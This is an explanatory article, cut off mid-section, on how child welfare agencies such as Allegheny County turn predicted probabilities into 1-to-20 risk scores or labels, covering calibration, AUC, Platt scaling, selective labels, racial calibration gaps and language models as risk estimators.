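# Turning model probabilities into risk scores for frontline staff

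## What a risk score is and why agencies show one

A risk score is a number, colour or label that places a case on a scale by the chance of a defined future event. A statistical model estimates that chance from records of past cases. Lenders, courts and hospitals use risk scores, and so do some child protection agencies, mainly at the hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Each report is called a referral and may name several children. Staff screen in the referrals they investigate and screen out the rest. In the federal fiscal year 2024, American agencies received 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1% of them, according to the federal data in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*.

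Suppose a teacher calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, about two siblings who often come to school hungry and unwashed. State law requires an investigation within 24 hours if a caller describes abuse or severe neglect, but the county can choose whether to investigate a milder allegation like this one. A call screener takes down the details, adds the other people in the household and clicks once to get a risk score from 1 to 20, say 16, shown with a picture of a thermometer. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), and the hotline received 15,768 of them in 2017, with 4 to 15 screeners on shift at a time.

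The 16 comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county has used since August 2016. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first version was built. The researchers used 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, one for each child in each referral. Each record held what the county's databases contained, as of the day of the call, about the child and the other people involved, including earlier referrals, jail bookings, welfare receipt and behavioural health care. It also held what happened over the next two years, including whether the child went into foster care, which the field calls a placement. The researchers tried more than 800 variables, kept 71 for predicting placement and estimated a weight for each.

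When the screener clicks, the software looks up the same facts for the new family, applies the weights and calculates a probability. The screener does not see this probability. A further step converts it into the 16 or, for some very high and very low scores, into a label. The county has since rebuilt the model more than once. In an April 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the predicted outcome as a judge ordering the child's removal from home within two years of the report.

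The Douglas County Decision Aide, used in screening since February 2019 in a wealthy suburb of Denver, Colorado, also gives a score from 1 to 20 for removal within two years. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) explains that small teams of caseworkers and supervisors meet each morning to review the previous day's referrals, and see the score only after they have reached a preliminary decision. The county's training stressed that the score summarizes the family's history and does not reflect the current allegation. The score and the teacher's account are therefore separate pieces of evidence, and someone has to weigh them against each other.

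### What the probability means and how to check it

The predicted probability is the model's raw output, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of a specific outcome within a set period. A probability of 0.18 for foster care placement within two years is a forecast that 18 of every 100 children with that value will enter foster care in that time.

Whether 0.18 is high depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. In the Allegheny referrals of 2010 to 2014, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that 9% of children entered foster care within two years. The rate was 13% among children whose referral the county screened in for investigation and 5% among the rest. A probability of 0.18 is therefore twice the overall rate but about 1.4 times the rate for investigated children. The rate for investigated children is the fairer comparison for the first AFST,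 because its placement model estimated what would happen if the county investigated.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed rates. If 200 children have a prediction of 0.20 and 40 of them enter foster care, the model is calibrated at that value. If only 20 do, the prediction is twice the observed rate. One child's outcome can't show whether the model is calibrated, because a prediction of 0.20 is compatible with either outcome.

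A model's ability to rank cases is a different property, usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher prediction than a random case without it. For example, if two children who entered foster care had predictions of 0.30 and 0.12, and three who did not had predictions of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05, there are six possible pairs. The child at 0.30 has the higher prediction in all three of its pairs and the child at 0.12 in two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

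The AFST's developers first reported an AUC of about 0.76 for placement. Allegheny County Department of Human Services later corrected the figure to 0.70, because a problem in how the researchers split their data had inflated it. An AUC of 0.70 means that if each child who went on to foster care is paired with each child who did not, the child who went on to foster care had the higher prediction in seven pairs out of ten. The county gives this number in answer to the question "How accurate is the AFST?", so readers could wrongly take it to mean that 70% of the predictions are right.

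One more scale matters for later, because it is where many models do their arithmetic. The Douglas County model is a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.09 has log-odds of about −2.3. Suppose some feature, an earlier referral perhaps, adds 0.7 to the log-odds. For a child who would otherwise be at 9%, the probability rises to about 17%. For a child at 50% it rises to about 67%. The weight is the same in both cases, but the change in percentage points is more than twice as large in the latter. (The first AFST used probit regression, a close relative with a slightly different scale.)

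Good ranking and correct probabilities can come apart completely. Imagine 500 referred children, 50 of whom enter foster care, and two models that sort them into the same two groups:

| Group | Children | Entered foster care | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Lower risk | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Both models rank the children in the same order, so they have the same AUC, about 0.72 if a tie counts as half. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B's probabilities add up to 290 placements where 50 occur. A score based only on a child's rank would be the same under either model, so a screener could not tell from it that Model B greatly overestimates placements.

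Implausible probabilities reached caseworkers in Illinois, where the state's child welfare department used a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback to rate children's risk of death or severe injury in the next two years. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding that the tool displayed a probability of 90% or higher for more than 4,100 children, including 369 at 100%. If those figures had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of the children would have died or suffered severe injury within two years. The tool's maker, Eckerd Connects, replied that the scores measured how closely a child resembled past victims and did not forecast an outcome. It called the wording on the state's portal "confusing" and also blamed errors in the state's data. The ranking also seems to have been poor, since the department's director dropped the programme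 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

### Why staff see a score in place of the percentage

Agencies most often argue that a score saves time. Allegheny's screeners could already open records from several public services on every person in a referral, but reading and making sense of them all was slow. A model processes them much faster. Oregon ran a similar tool for some years, and Oregon DHS said the whole calculation took about nine seconds and required no extra typing by the screener.

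Agencies also show a score to make decisions more consistent. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that before the AFST, a father's recent jail record might count towards an investigation for one child and go unnoticed for another. When researchers scored old referrals, the decisions looked erratic. Douglas County had screened in 46% of the children with the lowest score, of whom 0.3% entered foster care within two years. It had screened out over 40% of those with the highest score, and 27% of that group later came back in a new referral and entered foster care. This comparison uses only the outcome that the model predicts, entry into foster care, and an allegation can deserve an investigation even if removal is very unlikely. Showing a score also does not by itself make staff consistent. Allegheny County's evaluation of the AFST found no gain in consistency within individual screeners, although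 it studied only 11 screeners and could have missed any gain that wasn't very large.

Investigators are also scarce. Oregon's screeners sent 43% of 67,466 reports for investigation in 2012 and 51% of 85,974 in 2018, so the number of investigations rose by about half in six years. The federal Administration for Children and Families makes a similar case in *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, which presents the models as a way to divert low-risk families, identify urgent cases and make better use of the available foster homes.

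These reasons support using a model, but they don't explain why staff should see a score of 16 rather than a probability of 18%, since a percentage would appear just as fast and be just as uniform. Agencies tend to say little about that choice, so readers have to infer the reasoning.

One argument for showing a score instead of a probability is that probabilities can look more precise than they are. Displaying 17.6% for one child and 18.3% for another suggests a difference that a model with an AUC of 0.70 cannot support. This is a fair worry, but rounding the percentages mostly fixes it, and a step from 15 to 16 on a twenty-point scale can look just as exact.

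The other argument is that small percentages look negligible. A child with an 18% chance of entering foster care has twice the average risk, but a busy screener may read "18%" as "unlikely" and move on. A high score would make the same screener look again. This seems the better of the two arguments, but the highest scores can make the risk look greater than it is. About half of the children whom the first AFST ranked as highest risk entered foster care after an investigation, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services, and few people who see a 20 out of 20 would guess that the figure is that low.

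Showing the probability keeps the outcome and the time limit in view, because a percentage has to be the chance of a particular event. A score shown alone makes it easier to lose track of what the model predicts, and this has happened in Allegheny County's own publicity. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" within two years, although the model predicts removal by a court. Harm can occur without a removal, and the records that a model learns from cannot show every case of harm.

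Labels have the same weakness. Oregon DHS's manual describes two imaginary tools for classifying tumours, each with a tier called "Extreme". Biopsies find cancer in 14% of that tier under one tool and in 50% under the other. The manual uses the pair to show what a useful classifier looks like, but a doctor who saw only the word "Extreme" could not tell whether the chance of cancer was 14% or 50%.

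An advantage of a percentage is that staff can check it against outcomes, which they can't do with a score of 16 on a scale from 1 to 20. If children with a forecast of 18% enter foster care at a rate of 9%, anyone who keeps count will find out. Displayed percentages did alarm and overwhelm caseworkers in Illinois, but those percentages were not credible as probabilities, and a scale from 1 to 20 would have hidden the fault without fixing it. Both arguments against the percentage are arguments against a percentage shown alone. "About 18 in 100, compared with 9 in 100 for all referred children" is rounded and gives the reader a comparison, though it is only worth showing if the 18 is right.

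### How many agencies use such tools

Most American agencies rely on manual tools for these decisions rather than predictive models, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). These tools are questionnaires with fixed weights that a worker fills in. The most common is Structured Decision Making, and about two thirds of states use some version of it. At a federal meeting in December 2025, representatives of 21 state and local agencies discussed predictive models. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that only four of the states present had counties that used them: California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania. Oregon may not belong on that list, since it had by then given up its hotline tool.

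An older count, from ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), is higher. It found agencies in at least 11 states using predictive tools, and agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C. that had considered them. The two counts do not show a decline, because the 2021 survey searched the whole country and looked beyond the hotline, while the later figure covers only the agencies at one meeting.

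Federal money is now increasing the number of child welfare agencies that use predictive analytics. In August 2026 the Administration for Children and Families awarded about $600,000 each to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation for three-year pilots due to start on 30 September. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* still described existing users as "a handful". Only some of the new projects concern hotline calls; others deal with foster placements or paperwork. Even where agencies adopt risk scores, the scores may have little influence on decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that staff passed over middling scores and seldom changed a decision to fit the score.

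Illinois gave up its tool in 2017 because of bad predictions, but Oregon dropped its tool for different reasons. Oregon had modelled its hotline tool on the AFST and added a statistical correction meant to even out errors between racial groups. In May 2022 the state told staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June, and it replaced the tool with Structured Decision Making. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the state wanted to reduce disparities in who gets investigated, and that a spokesman declined to say what disparities, if any, it had found in the tool.

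## Whether the probability is right before it is scaled

Before an agency tells staff that a child's risk is "about 18 in 100", it should check the model's calibration. An analyst takes old cases that weren't used to build the model, sorts them by predicted probability and groups them into bins. In each bin, the analyst compares the average prediction with the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. A reliability diagram plots the predictions on the horizontal axis and the observed shares on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal, and a point below it means the model overestimated risk in that bin.

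Koli and Jely (2026), in *Explainable AI for Screening Abuse-Related Trauma in Bangladeshi Children*, ran this check on a model that screens children for trauma caused by abuse. They thought it unethical to collect records of abused children for an unproven tool, so they generated 500 artificial cases, 116 of them positive. In the highest bins, the model predicted risks of roughly 85% to 97%, but only 65% to 83% of the cases were positive. Koli and Jely sensibly declined to interpret the middle bins, which held 9 to 26 cases each. If 8 of 16 cases in a bin are positive, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 72%, which is compatible with almost any prediction in the middle of the scale.

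The usual summary of such a diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed rate − average prediction|

Model B's predictions were 0.60 too high for 100 children and 0.45 too high for 400, so its ECE is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.48. The trauma model's ECE was 0.074, which looks small because most cases fell outside the bins with the worst errors.

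The ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for 50 children and an 8% risk for another 50, but 8% of the first group and 2% of the second enter foster care. A single bin from 0 to 10% has an average prediction of 5% and an observed rate of 5%, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, it is 0.06. This matters in child protection, where the base rate is low and ten equal-width bins would put most children in the first one or two. Bins with equal numbers of children show more detail in that range. Very small bins cause the opposite problem, because chance variation in each one pushes the ECE up even if the model is perfectly calibrated. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. A model that predicts 9% for every child is calibrated if 9% enter foster care, but it can't identify which children are at higher risk.

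### Correcting a probability

If a model's errors follow a regular pattern, an analyst can correct its output without rebuilding it. The most common method is Platt scaling, which Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, describe as essentially refitting a logistic regression. The only input to this small regression is the model's own output. For a model that already produces probabilities, the formula is

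corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The analyst chooses a and b so that the corrected probabilities fit the outcomes of held-out cases as closely as possible. If a is 0 and b is 1, the probabilities stay the same. A value of b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, and a negative value of a lowers all predictions.

For a model like the trauma screener, in which a prediction of 0.90 is too high, the fit might give a = −0.25 and b = 0.5. The log-odds of 0.90 are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, and subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.85, which converts back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.85), or about 0.70. The same correction changes 0.50 to 0.44 and 0.10 to 0.21, so this model was overconfident at both ends. Because b is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the cases or the AUC.

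Real corrections can be this large even for a model that ranks cases almost perfectly. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children at two German hospitals. In Regensburg, its AUC was 0.982, but its calibration slope was 0.513 and its intercept −0.060. In Düsseldorf, the slope was 1.113 and the intercept −2.936. With the slope as b and the intercept as a, the formula turns a raw 0.90 into about 0.74 in Regensburg and 0.38 in Düsseldorf, so a correction from one site can be badly wrong at another.

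Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative. It assumes only that the true risk never falls as the prediction rises, and it fits the set of rising steps closest to the outcomes. Suppose four equal groups with predictions of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have observed rates of 0.50, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.70. The second and third are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 0.61. This can fix errors of any shape, but it creates ties, and a step based on few cases will reflect noise. Platt scaling seems safer when data are scarce because it estimates only two numbers, although Chen and colleagues suggest isotonic regression in that case.

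The choice of method may matter little when there is plenty of data. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) compared both methods on about 63,000 elderly patients. The raw models overestimated the risk of hospitalisation, and either method brought predictions into line with outcomes, though only up to a predicted risk of 0.5. Few patients usually have predictions above that level, but the limit is a problem for an agency because the highest predictions trigger action.

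A third correction applies if the base rate has changed but the model is otherwise sound. It multiplies the odds of every prediction by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Suppose researchers build a model in a county where 13% of investigated children enter foster care, and an agency wants to use it in a county where 6% do. A prediction of 0.30 then becomes about 0.15. This works only if children who enter foster care have similar records in both counties, and so do children who don't. That assumption may well be false if the second county's rate is lower because its judges are more reluctant to remove children.

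Developers sometimes distort the base rate on purpose. Allegheny County Department of Human Services, while preparing version 2 of the AFST, tried a model made of many decision trees in which each placed child counted 4.43 times during training. That should inflate the odds by about the same factor, so a raw output of 0.50 would mean a risk of about 0.18. This does no harm if the agency uses only the ranking, but the raw number would be seriously misleading if displayed. The county eventually chose LASSO instead, a regression method that discards weak variables.

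### Why a good result on old cases may not hold

Calibration on old cases is evidence about those cases, and the world may since have changed. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, point out that Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse at the end of 2014. Referrals rose, but the AFST's training data came from before the change. (Outdated cut points cause a similar problem later, when the probability becomes a score.)

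Another problem, which newer data would not fix, is that past decisions determine which cases have a usable outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The county had 82,211 records for version 2 but used only the 45,801 in which it had screened the child in, training the model on 32,224 and testing it on the other 13,577. But in use, the model scores every referral, including the kind that the county used to screen out.

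This could bias the predictions. Two children might have identical records, but the screener investigates only the first, whose caller sounds frightened and gives a detailed account, and not the second, whose caller is vague. If children like the first are more likely to need removal, a model that learns only from investigated children will overestimate the risk for children like the second. Testing the model on investigated children cannot reveal this error. Chouldechova and colleagues found in preliminary work that their models still performed well on screened-out children who were soon referred again and investigated. That is mildly reassuring, but children who are referred again quickly are probably not typical of screened-out children.

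An investigation can also change the outcome. Suppose 100 families have the same records, and each would have a 50% chance of a new referral if nobody intervened. The agency investigates 60 of them and gives help that cuts their chance to 10%. Six of those 60 families and 20 of the other 40 are referred again, for a total of 26. A model trained on these outcomes will predict a risk of 0.26, and a standard reliability diagram will show it to be perfectly calibrated. But a screener deciding whether to leave such a family alone needs the risk without intervention, which is 0.50.

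Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose predicting the outcome under one specified decision, in this case no investigation. The method is to train only on cases that the agency screened out. For this to give the right answer for all families, three assumptions must hold:

- Investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome.
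- The data include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the risk.
- Every kind of case had some chance of being screened out.

Nobody can test the second assumption, and the example of the frightened caller shows how it might fail. The third assumption fails for allegations that the county must investigate by law, though a score is not much use for those.

Checking such a model is harder than training it, because the outcome without an investigation is unknown for every family that the agency investigated. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate. For each case in a bin, the analyst first estimates s, the risk without an investigation. If the agency screened the case out, the analyst adds (Y − s)/(1 − π) to s, where Y is 1 if a new referral followed and 0 if not, and π is the estimated chance that the agency would investigate such a case. The analyst then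 compares the average over the bin with the predictions. If π is 0.75, the difference Y − s is multiplied by four, because the case represents itself and three similar ones that the agency investigated. The estimate is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the average comes out right if either s or π is well estimated.

They tested this on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls, with a new referral within six months as the outcome. On a standard check, the ordinary model appeared well calibrated and the counterfactual one appeared to overestimate risk. The doubly robust check instead showed that the counterfactual model was well calibrated and the ordinary one underestimated risk. They also tested how well each model's scores distinguished investigated children who later entered foster care from those who did not. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the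 counterfactual model's was 0.62. Although 0.62 is still weak, the result supports the claim that the ordinary model gave low scores to families whom investigations had helped.

The AFST instead predicts the chance of placement if the county investigates. Training on investigated children suits this purpose, but it relies on the same untestable assumption that the records capture whatever made screeners choose those children.

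Modellers easily overlook all this, and code that language models write for them often fails to account for it too. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write code for a child welfare risk model from artificial hotline records. Without guidance, none of the 169 responses from six older models estimated what the risk would be if there were no investigation, but 34 of the 150 from five newer models did. In another 86 of those 150, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct for it. When the prompt described in plain language how screening affects outcomes, the newer models' code was right almost every time.

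### Placement stands in for harm

Even a perfect forecast of placement predicts only what an agency and a court will do. Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for predicting placement. It is directly observable and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Call screeners also don't decide on placements, so they are less able to make the model's predictions come true. The first AFST also predicted new referrals, but the county dropped that model from version 2, partly because custody disputes can produce many calls about the same family and partly because referrals are the most racially disproportionate step in the process.

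The worry about placement is similar. If caseworkers or judges remove children more readily from some families than from equally dangerous ones, the model will learn that difference as a difference in danger. The county therefore looked for evidence from outside the child welfare system by linking its records to those of the UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. It compared children who met its high-risk definition, roughly those with scores of 18 or more, with all the others. The table gives the odds ratios for a hospital or emergency visit after the referral, with 95% intervals in brackets.

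| Children | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

An odds ratio of 1.73 means that if 10% of the other children had an injury visit, about 16% of the high-risk children did. So the score is related to something doctors recorded and isn't just a forecast of the agency's own behaviour. The county also found that higher scores went with more deaths and near-deaths.

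The relationship is modest, though, and weaker for abusive injuries than for injuries in general. More troubling, the odds ratio for cancer among non-Black children (1.68) is higher than the one for abusive injury (1.60). The county included cancer as a placebo, since maltreatment shouldn't cause it, and concluded that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". That conclusion doesn't hold for non-Black children. The cancer interval is wide, so the result may partly be chance, but the score might also reflect something else, such as how often a family uses this hospital. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the 82,211 records describe only 46,507 children. Because odds ratios concern ranking, they cannot show whether a placement probability of 0.20 is correct, or what it implies about the chance of an injury.

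### Differences by race

All four odds ratios are lower for Black children, so a high score predicts later injuries less strongly for them than for other children. The AUC for placement in version 2 is weaker evidence of the same difference. It was 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for non-Black children, with overlapping intervals.

Checking calibration by race means comparing outcomes for children of different races who have the same score. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with a reconstruction of the first AFST and 14,417 records held out of training. Among screened-in children with a score of 20, 50% of Black children and 30% of White children entered foster care. White children with a score of 20 were placed at about the same rate as Black children with a score of 18. A more flexible model had a similar gap at the top of the scale, and the county noted a slight gap in version 2.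 Such gaps also occur outside child protection. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) compared four kinds of model that forecast reoffending, and three failed a statistical test of equal calibration for Black and White people.

On its face, the Allegheny result means that the tool overestimated risk for White children relative to Black children. An analyst could remove the gap by applying Platt scaling to each group separately, which would raise the top probabilities for Black children relative to White children. But this assumes that placement is an accurate measure of risk. If some of the extra placements of Black children came from bias in removal decisions, the correction would build that bias into the probabilities. The hospital data don't support raising Black children's scores, because high scores were a weaker sign of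 injury for them. The dispute is about whether placement measures the same thing in both groups, which better statistics can't settle.

In the re-referral data, the counterfactual model of Coston and colleagues looked unfair to Black families under the standard check but was well calibrated for both groups under the doubly robust check. The county had investigated Black families more often, and those investigations had lowered their observed rate of new referrals.

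### High risk is different from likely benefit

Suppose one family has a 60% chance of a serious injury to a child if the agency does nothing and 55% if it steps in, while another family's chances are 30% and 10%. A risk score ranks the first family higher, even though intervening lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in that family and 20 in the second. Coston and colleagues distinguish choosing cases by risk from choosing them by how much intervening would help. They note that child protection agencies are supposed to identify the riskiest cases, because they must respond to any child in serious danger. That rule is defensible for deciding whom to investigate, but less convincing for deciding who should get a scarce place on a parenting programme.

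Ranking families by benefit requires two probabilities of the same outcome for each family, one with the intervention and one without. For screening decisions, an agency would need to measure something like later injuries rather than foster care placement. A child normally enters foster care only after an investigation, so if placement were the outcome, investigating would nearly always seem to do harm. Ideally, the agency would also assign some of its services at random.

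### Probabilities from language models

A developer can now describe a case in words and ask a general-purpose language model for the risk, instead of fitting a model to local records. There are three common ways to get a number. The first is to ask a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word. If A is the outcome of interest, the risk is P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)), averaged over both orders of the answers. The second is to ask the model to state the risk as a number. The third is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model predicts the outcome. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used the first two.

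The way a model is asked for a probability makes a large difference. Cruz and colleagues asked 17 models whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000. When the question was multiple choice, models with only their initial training on text gave probabilities clustered around 0.5. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1 whether or not the facts justified that confidence. Asking for a number instead usually worked better for the tuned models. For GPT-4o mini, it reduced the calibration error from 0.24 to 0.05, though the AUC also fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

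Besides being overconfident, a model's probabilities can be too high or too low across the whole range. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, took next-word probabilities from four models on 31 datasets. GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24. The probabilities were shifted in this way in many datasets, although the ranking was reasonable.

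Letting a model reason before it answers can make its next-word probabilities useless. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b predict whether each of 3,228 hospital patients would die. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it gave one of the two answers a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. The reasoning usually ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which left little doubt about the next word. Jang and colleagues then trained a small model to set out the evidence for each outcome without a verdict, then further on known outcomes. Its average calibration error over five hospital datasets was 0.038.

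Newer models are better at ranking, but their stated probabilities still need checking. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four of them for the chance that each of 675 cancer drug trials would be completed.

| Model | AUC | Calibration error | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
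| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.219 | 0.024 |

DeepSeek's model answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. It ranked the trials far better than chance, but its average squared error was worse than if it had forecast the overall completion rate for every trial. The AUCs overstate how well all four models predict, because the trial records contained clues to the outcome and the models could identify many of the trials from their training data. On 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended, the AUCs were between 0.57 and 0.72. These lower AUCs are a better guide for child protection, where cases are confidential and should not be in a model's training data.

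Other tests also found poor calibration. In *AI4Fire* (2026), every main model's stated probabilities of fire danger were less well calibrated than a forecast based only on the calendar month. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a language model's average predicted risk of developing diabetes within a year was 0.213, while the true rate was 0.060. Platt scaling brought the predictions much closer to the observed rate, as it did for Fezzi's models, but it needs past cases with known outcomes. An agency with enough of these cases can also fit an ordinary logistic regression, which had a calibration error of 0.03 without any correction in Cruz and colleagues' census test.

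## Turning a probability into a scale, and what the scale hides

Suppose a model gives a child a probability of 0.20 of entering foster care within two years, and the agency has checked that the model's predictions match what happens. Most tools convert such a probability before displaying it. Some rank the case against past cases, some attach a label to a range of probabilities, and lenders turn the log-odds into points. With the settings in the examples below, 20% becomes a 17, "Medium" or 527.

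### Ranked groups

The AFST score shows how a child's predicted probability ranks against those of past cases. The developers ran the model on past cases, sorted them by predicted probability and divided them into twenty equal groups (ventiles). They then stored the nineteen probabilities that separate one group from the next. For a new child, the software calculates a probability and returns the number of the group it falls in, from 1 for the lowest probabilities to 20 for the highest. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and prisons use to assess the risk of reoffending, works in much the same way, using ten groups (deciles) and a comparison sample called the norm group.

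The table shows part of such a scale for an invented county with 2,000 past cases, 100 for each score. The numbers are made up, but the average probability, about 13%, is close to the placement rate among investigated children in Allegheny County.

| Score | From | To | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 8.7% | 1.0 |
| 11 | 8.7% | 9.8% | 1.1 |
| 14 | 12.3% | 13.8% | 1.5 |
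| 17 | 18.5% | 22.5% | 4.0 |
| 18 | 22.5% | 28.5% | 6.0 |
| 19 | 28.5% | 39.0% | 10.5 |
| 20 | 39.0% | 90.0% | 51.0 |

A child with a predicted probability of 20% gets a score of 17, which means that at least 80% of the past cases had a lower probability. The score depends on those past cases as much as on the child. If those cases had come from a county with many more high-risk families, the same child might have got a 12.

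A practical advantage of ranking is that only the order of the predictions matters. If developers apply Platt scaling and then recalculate the cut points, for example, every child keeps the same score. When the Allegheny County Department of Human Services compared models for version 2 of the AFST, three quite different methods had almost the same placement rate at each score, even though their raw outputs may have been on different scales. An agency can therefore replace its model without redesigning the screen. The drawback, as Model B illustrated earlier, is that nobody who sees only the scores will notice if the raw probabilities are far too high.

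### Fixed bands with labels

The second conversion sets the boundaries at fixed probabilities. In another invented example, an agency might call anything under 10% "Low", 10% to 25% "Medium", 25% to 50% "High" and 50% or more "Very high". A child at 20% is then "Medium" however high or low the other children in the county score. The number of cases in each band isn't fixed, so a month with many serious referrals produces more "High" labels.

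One principled way to place a boundary is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *m* be the cost of missing a child who will need removal and *c* the cost of a needless investigation. Investigating has the lower expected cost when

p × m > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (c + m)

If an agency considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless investigation, the boundary is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. Few agencies seem to set boundaries this way. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how developers of criminal justice tools make such choices and concluded that legal or theoretical considerations seldom determine the risk levels. Its example is a "high risk" band from 0.50 to 0.99, which groups people who are as likely as not to reoffend with people who are almost certain to.

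Labels can also come from a ranking, and may then be misleading. The first AFST gave screeners a label as well as a score. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that 1.8% of "low" cases ended in placement within two years, compared with 4.4% of "medium", 8.9% of "high" and 22.3% of "mandatory screen-in" cases. The rate for all cases was 9.7%, so "high" cases were slightly less likely than average to end in placement. One reason is that the label used the higher of two scores, one predicting placement and the other predicting new referrals. "High" cases were more likely than average to be referred again (54.8% against 44.4%), but a screener who took the label to mean a high risk of foster care would have been mistaken.

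The same report compares the Allegheny model with Structured Decision Making, a common questionnaire, using results from a 2014 study in California. The researchers divided the Allegheny cases so that each label covered about the same share of cases as in California.

| Label | Share of cases (California / Allegheny) | Removed within 18 months, California | Placed within two years, Allegheny |
|---|---|---|---|
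| Low | 25% / 24% | 2% | 2% |
| Moderate | 45% / 44% | 4% | 6% |
| High | 23% / 25% | 9% | 16% |
| Very high | 7% / 7% | 13% | 36% |

Vaithianathan and colleagues present this as evidence that their model separates cases better, but that is hard to judge because the figures come from two places with different follow-up periods. The table does show that "Very high" can mean 13% under one tool and 36% under another, even when each puts 7% of cases in that group.

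Different tools can give the same person different labels. In *State v. Gordon*, a 2018 Iowa case that Greene and colleagues describe, a tool with three categories rated a man as high risk for another sexual offence, while a tool with five categories rated him as average. Because the tools divide the range differently, the ratings may have conflicted less than they appeared to, but the court could not tell from the labels alone.

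### Points on a log-odds scale

Credit scores usually come from a different formula. Lenders work with the odds that a borrower will be "good" (repay) rather than "bad" (default), so a higher score means a lower risk:

score = offset + factor × ln(good:bad odds)

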